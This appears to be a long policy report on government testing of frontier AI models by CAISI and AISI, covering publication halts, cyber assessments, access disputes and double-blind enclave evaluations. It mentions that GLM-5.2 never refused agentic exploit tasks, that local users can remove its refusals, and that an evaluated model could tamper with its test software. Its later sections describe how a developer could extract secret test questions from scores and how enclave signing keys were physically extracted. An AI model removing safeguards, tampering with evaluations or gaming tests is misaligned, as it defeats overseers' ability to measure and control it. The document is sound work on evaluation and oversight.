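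The Associated Press does not name the members of Congress who asked about the missing reports. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about a related problem, the unexplained process for restricting models such as Fable 5. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. A letter from the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, does cite the press reports about the halt in publication.

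### The assessments of July

CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released the results on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). That was five or six weeks after the Journal's article. On 23 July CAISI and AISI jointly published a shorter study of another Chinese model, Kimi K3 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Anyone can download and run either model.

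CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. Defenders therefore have little time to fix their systems before such abilities become freely available. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required an agent to build a working attack. Users who run the model on their own machines can also remove its refusals altogether.

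CAISI makes such comparisons by combining many benchmarks into one scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 100 points higher would have about a 64% chance, and one 400 points higher about 91%. CAISI can then see when American models reached the same level.

The report also contains cyber scores for three American models, which CAISI tested with some of their safeguards switched off.

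| Model | Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards controlling the program. Mythos Preview clearly leads on this test. GPT-5.5 scored about five points higher on the hacking challenges, but that gap could easily be due to chance if the margins are standard errors, as they are in CAISI's charts. The public therefore got some findings about American models in July, in the appendix of a report about a Chinese model, but no account of the weaknesses CAISI had found in the American models' safeguards.

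CAISI also found a fairly safe way to publish results on biology. It asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions from a private list and recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A score like that can't confirm that a dangerous recipe works, but it also makes a model that gives long, confident and wrong answers look as dangerous as one that answers correctly.

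The report describes CAISI's settings in enough detail for other researchers to repeat many of the public tests. Small choices in these settings can change the results. For example, scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's own tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also used a private software test that could not have been in any model's training data. On this test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

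There is no public sign of another assessment of a named model since July. In late November, the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment under its news but not the later one of Kimi K3, so the page isn't a complete record.

CAISI has continued to publish general methods, so the Associated Press was wrong to report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". It helped write the incident practices and build the DualChem chemistry test, both released in October, and it released draft guidance on uplift studies in November. But this newer work mostly helps people who test models. A hospital choosing between two AI agents would learn more from the agents' scores on hijacking tests.

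### Possible reasons for the halt

The executive order gave officials a plausible security reason to pause publication. The NSA was about to build a classified cyber benchmark, and it would have been awkward for a civilian centre to publish cyber scores before officials had decided what to keep secret.

The July report makes this hard to accept as the whole explanation. Published two weeks before the deadline for the benchmark, it included a score for how well Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld as too dangerous, builds attacks. CAISI already kept results on unreleased models confidential, so a wish to protect those results doesn't seem to explain the change either.

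A struggle over who controls testing fits the evidence better. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The section on AI threats in the June security memorandum, NSPM-11, names security officials but not CAISI. This account has a weakness too, since the anonymous officials may have been on the losing side.

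OpenAI lobbied for CAISI and called for it to have more money and responsibilities. OpenAI had a commercial reason, because companies worried that security officials might delay their releases. The White House adviser David Sacks worried instead that overzealous testing would slow the industry, whoever ran it.

Nobody has publicly explained why CAISI could publish again in July. Perhaps officials never meant to stop assessments of Chinese models for long, since the president's AI Action Plan asks for them. The new testing framework also reportedly excludes models anyone can download, so a report on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would not have interfered with it.

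### A small centre with no permanent head

CAISI has a regular budget of $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Its 2026 funding is therefore about $15 million, according to Transformer, and AISI still has almost six times as much.

CAISI would have trouble paying for the most informative tests out of its annual appropriation. The Active Site laboratory trial, for example, cost $1.9 million, nearly a fifth of that amount.

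CAISI also has less than a third of AISI's staff. Its specialists include Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. But in a team this small, each departure does more damage. Early in 2025, most employees were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss, and they were bracing for cuts by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reports that the institute escaped the cuts at that point, partly because it had support in Congress and the industry. The Associated Press says people have left since then, but gives no number.

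The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course*. In June 2025, Lutnick complained that national security had served as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and removed "safety" from the institute's name. Its main duties hardly changed, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Chris Fall resigned as director in August 2026 after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has been serving as acting director, and the centre has changed its name again, to include "super intelligence".

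Some members of Congress want to make CAISI's position more secure. No law sets out its current duties, so officials can change them without a vote in Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would put those duties into law and raise CAISI's budget to $20 million. The draft of a broader bill would authorise $100 million. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists goes further and calls for the Commerce Department to sponsor a new research centre. It argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work needs.

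### What a civilian tester can do

CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it can hire university security researchers without waiting months for clearances. It can also work openly with academics. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, and CAISI built CTF-Archive from challenges on an Arizona State University platform. Outside researchers can rerun either test and ask CAISI to explain any difference in scores.

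The NSA can also publish unclassified work, and it put its name to the October incident practices. But it would have to check every assessment for classified material before release. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing findings with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control.

An intelligence agency has advantages that CAISI would not gain from a bigger budget. It can watch foreign hackers at work, so it may know whether a model solves a problem that has been holding them back. It can also test a model against classified networks. CAISI can report that Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, but it may not know how much the model would help a particular hostile government.

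The two kinds of agency could help each other. If NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service planned to hijack AI agents through calendar invitations, it couldn't publish a warning without revealing how it found out. But it could ask CAISI, through the TRAINS Taskforce, to look closely at calendar invitations in its next round of tests. CAISI's hijacking test already covers emails, calendar events and documents, so the request would attract little attention. CAISI could then publish the results for every model, and companies could protect themselves without learning the secret. If CAISI can't publish, only the companies that officials choose to tell will benefit.

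Developers are also hiring private evaluators, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. One role is to put competing companies' models through the same test and show buyers the results, as the US road safety agency does with crash tests. A private evaluator working for one developer usually sees only that developer's models, and the developer can end the arrangement.

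### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press did not say which White House office CAISI's staff now reportedly answer to. Its two sources asked for anonymity to protect current employees, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

Some people think the arrangement could give CAISI more prominence, and perhaps more money. It lacked influence in June, when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. CAISI appears to have tested the model involved days earlier, and officials briefed Fall on its abilities. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest between senior officials, advisers and business leaders. If CAISI's experts had taken part in those discussions, they could at least have said whether the alleged bypass was serious.

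A testing body can work closely with political leaders and still publish its findings, as Britain's AISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute has continued to report embarrassing weaknesses in developers' models. Transformer also reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's technical reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Those documents may understate CAISI's work, because CAISI reports to developers in confidence and they decide what to mention.

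The hope of more money is a less convincing explanation, because Congress sets CAISI's regular budget. White House support could help win votes, but lawmakers who tried to add more than $20 million to the June bill ran into a spending limit set by the House Appropriations Committee.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. If the Journal's sources are right, officials have already suppressed some by stopping publication in June. There is no public evidence that they have altered any. The GLM-5.2 report, written a month after the reported halt, includes findings in the Chinese model's favour, such as that it resisted hijacking better than other models that anyone can download.

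CAISI was not neutral before November either. In March NIST listed supporting the adoption of American AI among the centre's aims, and the centre's official duties include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. Publishing a finding that an American model was dangerous could make both tasks harder. The informal reporting arrangement makes this worse, because an official can ask for a change by phone and leave no record for Congress to find.

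Publishing jointly with AISI, as CAISI did for Kimi K3, offers some protection, because the White House could not change a result without getting the British to agree or risking a public disagreement. Both institutes could test Kimi K3 without permission because its developer had released the weights. To assess a closed American model jointly, they would both need access from its developer.

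## US pressure to test models before Britain does

In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The office's head had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing.

Politico first reported the story on 24 September, citing a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, so the account doesn't depend on American sources alone.

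The US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to Westminster Brief, a British minister had told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had both Mythos and Fable before release. Both statements can be true if American agencies saw those models first and AISI saw them next, before the public did.

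### Which models AISI missed

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the only model that British officials have confirmed AISI did not receive. Anthropic had already withheld it two weeks before Politico's report. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. The restriction may therefore have been a general limit on foreign access.

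When it announced the model, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad. It gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. OpenAI declined to comment on the request, and there is no public evidence that it withheld a model. De Zoete pointed out in the letter that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, but ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything else.

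The White House has cited no legal basis for the request, but both companies had recent reasons to comply. In June the same office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Anthropic had just spent eighteen days in private negotiations to resolve the export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, says the department rarely used the power behind that order.

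British officials played down the effect of the September request. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports a government statement that AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies. The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations arguing that AISI should play a leading role in global AI safety.

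### How access returned

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to questions about it. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had worked to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

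Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The restriction probably lasted longer, since Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1 by 9 September at the latest.

Narayan named only one model under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request did not mention Google, so this is poor evidence that the other two companies had resumed sharing. The evidence for OpenAI is better. On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The model breached it in just over five hours, and AISI says this was the test's first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI ran the model without its usual safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do, so OpenAI must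 have cooperated, either before or after release. The only evidence for Anthropic is AISI's plan to run the same test on other companies' models, which is less concrete.

When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* had made the same point after the June export controls. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to prepare for losing access again by developing work that doesn't require it, such as setting requirements for private British testing firms and researching ways to trace what AI agents do.

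### What the two countries had agreed

The request went against two years of cooperation. On 1 April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop tests together. The institutes planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and agreed to explore staff exchanges. The memorandum gave neither country the right to see a company's model.

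Within months, the institutes moved from testing a public model to testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. Each ran its own tests on Claude, and they then compared findings. For their 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, they received training data as well as models and classifiers, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site.

Both also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI has coordinated it since December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

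### What allies can pass to each other

Governments can share testing methods most easily, as AISI did by releasing its Inspect evaluation framework. They can also lend an ally a simulated network, as long as the ally doesn't reveal the solution to developers.

Governments usually need the developer's consent to share results about an unreleased model. A company can avoid this problem by giving both the American and British institutes access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. To share classified results, governments also need the consent of the country that produced them. The NSA could send a classified finding to GCHQ, its partner since the 1940s, and GCHQ could brief AISI staff who hold clearances. But GCHQ would normally need American permission before telling Kenya or Singapore.

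Staff exchanges avoid some of these problems, because a visitor can learn a method by practising it and then use it at home. But a visitor's nationality can still restrict what they can access. A British tester on loan to CAISI, for example, would presumably have lost access to Fable 5 during the June restrictions.

The full network can work most freely on models that anyone can download. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1. They didn't need any company's permission, and the testing put no unreleased product at risk.

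### What a second tester adds

Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws, and CAISI and AISI each find 70 of them. The benefit of having both test it depends on how many flaws both miss.

| How the methods compare | Share of CAISI's misses that AISI also misses | Flaws both miss | Extra flaws AISI finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each covers the other's gaps | 0% | 0 | 30 |
| Unrelated | 30% | 9 | 21 |
| Similar | 60% | 18 | 12 |
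| Identical | 100% | 30 | 0 |

AISI is an equally good tester in every row. If its methods are unrelated to CAISI's, it cuts the number of missed flaws from 30 to nine, but if it repeats CAISI's tests exactly, it finds nothing new. Real testers probably fall somewhere in between, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find and two teams that use the same software and developer briefing tend to look in the same places.

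Testers can also use the overlap between two lists of flaws to estimate how many remain. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the methods are unrelated, the testers would expect to have 49 flaws in common, and the estimated total is 70 × 70 / 49, or 100. They have found 91 between them, so they would correctly conclude that about nine remain. With the similar methods in the third row, they would have 58 flaws in common, and the formula gives a total of about 84. Having found 82, they would think only two or three remained, when the true number is 18.

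So two institutes that share every method as soon as they develop it may get a false sense of security. They would do better to test separately, then compare findings and exchange methods for the next model. Repeating the same test can still catch mistakes in the first tester's setup, such as the faulty prompt in AISI's July runs.

The institutes could divide the work instead. In 2025 CAISI looked for ways to take over ChatGPT Agent while AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards. Dividing the work covers more subjects in the same staff hours, but neither team can catch flaws the other misses. Having both teams test the most dangerous abilities is probably worth the extra hours, while dividing the work makes more sense for the rest.

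### Leaks, delay and the order of testing

Each additional institute that tests a model adds about the same risk of a leak but finds fewer new flaws. If every institute had an independent 1% chance of leaking a model's secrets, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with two institutes and almost 10% with all ten members of the network. If the testers use unrelated methods, a second tester finds 21 more of the 100 flaws, a third about six and a fourth about two. These numbers support sharing the most sensitive models with a few capable testers, though others could still play a smaller role. A Kenyan team, for example, might discover that a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili.

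*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that outside testers will need more access as models become more sophisticated. A careless or compromised tester could then reveal more. Under AISI's original arrangement with developers, however, the model weights stayed on the developers' computers, so a leak from AISI would be more likely to expose a jailbreak or details of a safeguard than the model itself.

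The White House's reason for going first is partly convincing. If a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, officials will want time to repair them before more people can use it. AISI's July tests, in which agents acted against real targets, might also worry a cautious official, although nobody has publicly cited them. But the argument is much stronger for keeping a model from foreign companies than from a small group of testers in a close ally. Those testers might find flaws that the American agencies had missed.

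Waiting can also leave those testers with little to do. If American agencies use the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and AISI then needs three weeks, the developer has to wait 51 days or launch before AISI has finished. Testing at the same time would take 30 days in total. Officials could get most of the security they want by letting AISI start on the same day, under the same storage and logging rules, and making only the wider group of foreign partners wait.

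### The European Commission's legal powers

AISI had no law to invoke when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate an EU-wide risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using an interface or the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

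It is unclear how much of this the Commission has used. No formal evaluation or fine is publicly known, though it could demand documents from a company without announcing it. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have agreed to send the Commission safety reports on their most capable models, which may reduce the need for formal demands.

These powers would probably not have given the Commission access to Mythos 5.1, because the Act covers models that a developer puts on the European market, and Anthropic offered this one only to American organisations. If Washington used export controls to forbid sharing a model already on sale in Europe, the developer would have to break one of the two laws or stop selling there. The Commission can put pressure on a company that wants European customers, but it has no general right to inspect a model before release. AISI often gets access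 before release because developers consent to it, and they can withdraw that consent.

The Act also limits what the Commission may do with a company's secrets. Officials and outside experts must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. They may exchange confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees confidentiality, so AISI could not count on seeing whatever the Commission obtained. These rules don't prevent theft. The Jakarta Post lists the Commission and a British government department among recent targets of AI-assisted cyberattacks, so a developer asked to hand over source code could reasonably want to know how either would store it.

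## Testing a secret model with secret questions

A developer would worry less about how a government stores its model if the testers never held a readable copy. Governments are just as reluctant to share their questions, which could end up in training data or reveal what an intelligence service knows. But to run the test, the model and the questions have to be on the same computer.

Usually the tester sends the questions to the developer's servers as readable text and relies on the company's promise to keep no logs, as AISI has done. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue that even an honest company can accidentally train on the questions. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. They know of no outside tester who has received a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

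OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, wants to replace the promise with a technical barrier. Its program, PySyft, runs the test inside a secure enclave, which is meant to stop either side from reading what the other puts in.

### How a secure enclave works

An enclave is a protected slice of a computer's processor and memory, isolated from the rest of the machine, as Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains. OpenMined's method uses one in six steps:

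1. The chipmaker builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to produce digital signatures. The maker publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One side starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's computer. The chip creates a new key, encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads, then signs it. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
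4. Each side compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If the software is open source, either side can build its own copy to find out what the fingerprint should be.
5. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the tester sends its encrypted questions.
6. Both sides approve the test program. The enclave runs it, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

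Approving the program is difficult when some of the code is secret. A developer may want to hide its software for running the model because it contains trade secrets, but hidden code could copy the tester's questions and send them out. OpenMined lets the developer black out parts of the code, then checks that those parts use only approved operations that can't send data anywhere, such as adding lists of numbers. The tester can hide parts of its marking code in the same way.

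### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined first tried the method on a language model in 2024, with AISI and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own. AISI supplied five rows of a public biology data set. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that.

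The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a joint test, but it protected no real secrets. The researcher running it could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would not accept for an unreleased product.

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), gives national security as one reason data, models or tests might have to stay confidential. But the only effects it mentions measuring are ones such as workforce productivity. It reports no trial, and no results from the partnership are public.

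On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first trials with real secrets on both sides. One was with AVERI, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, and used questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. The other was with Singapore's AI safety institute.

| | AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | AVERI and Google, 2026 | Singapore and Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
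| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, public | Unused prompts from AILuminate, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm | Private prompts about content harmful in Singapore |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 and AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud | Nvidia H100 and Intel processor in Google's cloud | Enclave in Google's cloud |
| Published score | None | None | None |

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the prompts or the replies. The public learned that the method can work but did not learn how safe the model is.

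"Frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash-Lite, a light model. Google's model card for it dates from July 2025, 13 months before the announcement. By autumn 2026 Google had moved on to Gemini 4 Carbon, which led one widely used ranking of AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Model size is the harder obstacle. The AVERI trial used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. The chips would have to exchange data constantly over encrypted links, and according to the 2024 report, even the timing of that traffic could reveal something about the model.

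### How much a result gives away

Even a perfect enclave can't protect information that the agreed result reveals. In a hypothetical example, a government tests a developer's model on 100 chemistry questions, and the model gets 70 right. The developer then submits two weaker versions, identical except that one lacks any knowledge of chlorine compounds and the other lacks any knowledge of purification.

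| Version | Overall score | What marks for each question would add |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 70 | Which 30 question numbers it got wrong |
| No chlorine chemistry | 62 | Questions 11–18 are now wrong |
| No purification | 60 | Questions 14–23 are now wrong |

From the scores alone, the developer learns that eight of the questions its model got right depend on chlorine chemistry and ten on purification, but not whether any depend on both. The marks for each question show that questions 14 to 18 depend on both, so the developer knows that purifying chlorine compounds is a common subject and can train its next model on it. Testing more versions would reveal more about each question.

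A dishonest developer could go further and train a model to answer correctly only when a question names a particular chemical. The total score would then show roughly how many questions name it, and the marks for individual questions would show which ones.

The information that test results reveal can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A list showing the mark for each of 100 questions can carry 100 bits. If the tester secretly shuffles the questions before every run, the list reveals no more than the score, because the developer can't match marks from one run with those from another. The tester can also limit how many versions a developer submits.

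All these precautions make the result less useful for fixing the model, because engineers can't tell from a score alone where to look. One compromise is to divide the test into five subjects of 20 questions each and report five scores. Together the scores carry at most 22 bits of information, and the developer could see from them which subject to work on. Its engineers would still have to write their own questions to find the fault.

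### Where the protection is weak

A cloud company could break an enclave's guarantees without the chipmaker's help, although Trask and colleagues say the two would have to collude. Researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology put a small device between a computer's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic and extracted the keys that chips use to sign fingerprints. With those keys, an attacker can run an AI program without protection and still appear to be using a genuine enclave. SecurityWeek reports that the attack works on the Intel and AMD technologies that these trials relied on, and can also undermine Nvidia's. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which the cloud company has.

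In the Gemini trials, Google had that access because it owned the computers as well as the model. There is no sign that Google misused it. AVERI also had to trust Google in other ways. Google's own services signed and checked the fingerprint report. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, and AVERI accepted it without being able to inspect it all, because replacing it with open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, disclose these weaknesses, but their claim of "cryptographic guarantees" overstates the protection in this trial. AVERI had better protection than a no-logs promise, but it still depended partly on Google's good faith.

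A host with no stake in the result would reduce that problem, but both sides would still rely on the chipmaker. Britain would be relying on American chips to keep its questions from American companies. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate prototype for auditors and developers who don't trust each other, and acknowledges the same dependence.

Software mistakes can also make an enclave insecure even when its hardware is sound. After auditing the enclaves behind WhatsApp's AI features, the security firm Trail of Bits advised developers to include all critical data in the fingerprint and never to trust anything left out of it (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Trail of Bits, 2026). For example, a settings file outside the fingerprint might change where a program sends its results without either side noticing.

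Agents are harder to test this way than models that answer one prompt at a time. AISI's "Zero Energy" test ran for more than five hours on a simulated company network. To protect a test like that, its designers would have to put every machine inside an enclave or connect it through an approved channel, and each connection could leak questions or weights.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer, because if a model tampered with its test software, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would shut down. But in their description, the chip takes the fingerprint when the software loads, so something would have to keep checking it during the run. One 2026 design, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, has a second model from a different vendor monitor the models inside the enclave. Testers could try a similar monitor on agents.

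Human marking was less of an obstacle. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged Gemini's replies, so Google saw neither the questions nor the answers. A government virologist could do the same in a secure room. The developer takes some risk, because someone with enough answers can try to train a copy of the model. *SpliTEE* (2026), another enclave design, does not cover such copying, but a developer could limit the number of questions.

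In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for sensitive work such as cyber tests and tests by governments. None of the published trials used classified questions. American agencies may process classified information only on systems authorised for it, and encrypting a commercial server's memory does not provide that authorisation.

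An agency could instead put the enclave in its own classified cloud. The enclave would then mainly protect the developer's weights from the government, which might persuade a company that has so far refused to hand over its weights to do so. But the developer also has to approve the test program, and if the program is classified, only the developer's employees with security clearances can read it.

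### Clearances, government computers and summaries

Governments have three older ways to work with a developer on secret findings. All three need less new technology than an enclave, and they differ in who can see the evidence.

| Route | Main cost | What it reveals | Where governments have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for the developer's staff | Months of background checks | Potentially everything, to a few employees | OpenAI's work with the US weapons laboratories |
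| The developer's model on government systems | Secure computers, and a new installation for each model | The model's answers to officials; nothing to the developer until they release it | NNSA's tests of Claude |
| Declassified summaries | Officials' time and lost detail | The kind of problem, but not the evidence | NNSA's list of risk indicators is the closest known case |

Security clearances let engineers see why a finding matters. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US national laboratories and said that researchers with clearances would advise on the safety of nuclear work. The US government also clears staff at companies that run power grids and other critical infrastructure, so it can brief them on threats. President Obama ordered officials to speed up those clearances in 2013.

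Frontier developers would find it difficult to get security clearances for whole teams, because the United States normally grants them only to its own citizens and many AI researchers are foreign. But even a few cleared employees can check whether a fix works and tell officials whether a proposed summary would be useful to an engineer.

A clearance is a poor way to protect held-out questions, because employees who have seen them may steer training towards them without meaning to, even if they never disclose them. A developer could avoid this by keeping its cleared staff away from training, but it would then have fewer people who can repair the model.

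Installing the model on government systems hides the test questions from everyone at the company. It suits long agent tests better than today's enclaves do, because officials can build a network around the model and watch it for as long as they like. But the developer has to trust the government with its weights, and testers may fall behind if each new version needs a new installation and security approval. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on a supercomputer, though for research rather than model testing, so the arrangement is practical for at least some companies.

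Developers can read declassified summaries without special access. American intelligence agencies write some reports with a "tear line". The text below the line gives the substance of the report without revealing its sources and methods, so officials can pass it to people with a lower clearance or none. A tester could do the same, reporting that a model "helps users get past a particular kind of industrial safety control" but leaving out the intelligence that prompted the question.

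The government sometimes decides that fixing a flaw matters more than keeping it secret. In January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw it had found in Windows, and Microsoft released a fix and publicly credited the agency. Officials could likewise tell a developer about a flaw in a model's safeguards. They would find it much harder to release a correct answer about a nuclear weapon, because no software update can make that answer harmless.

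Readers of a summary also have to take its finding on trust, because with the evidence removed they have little to check. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says that governments around the world don't want to depend on classified American assessments or on developers' own claims. American officials could let an ally's cleared experts read the full report and say publicly whether the summary is fair. This would take the experts a few days and reveal none of the questions.
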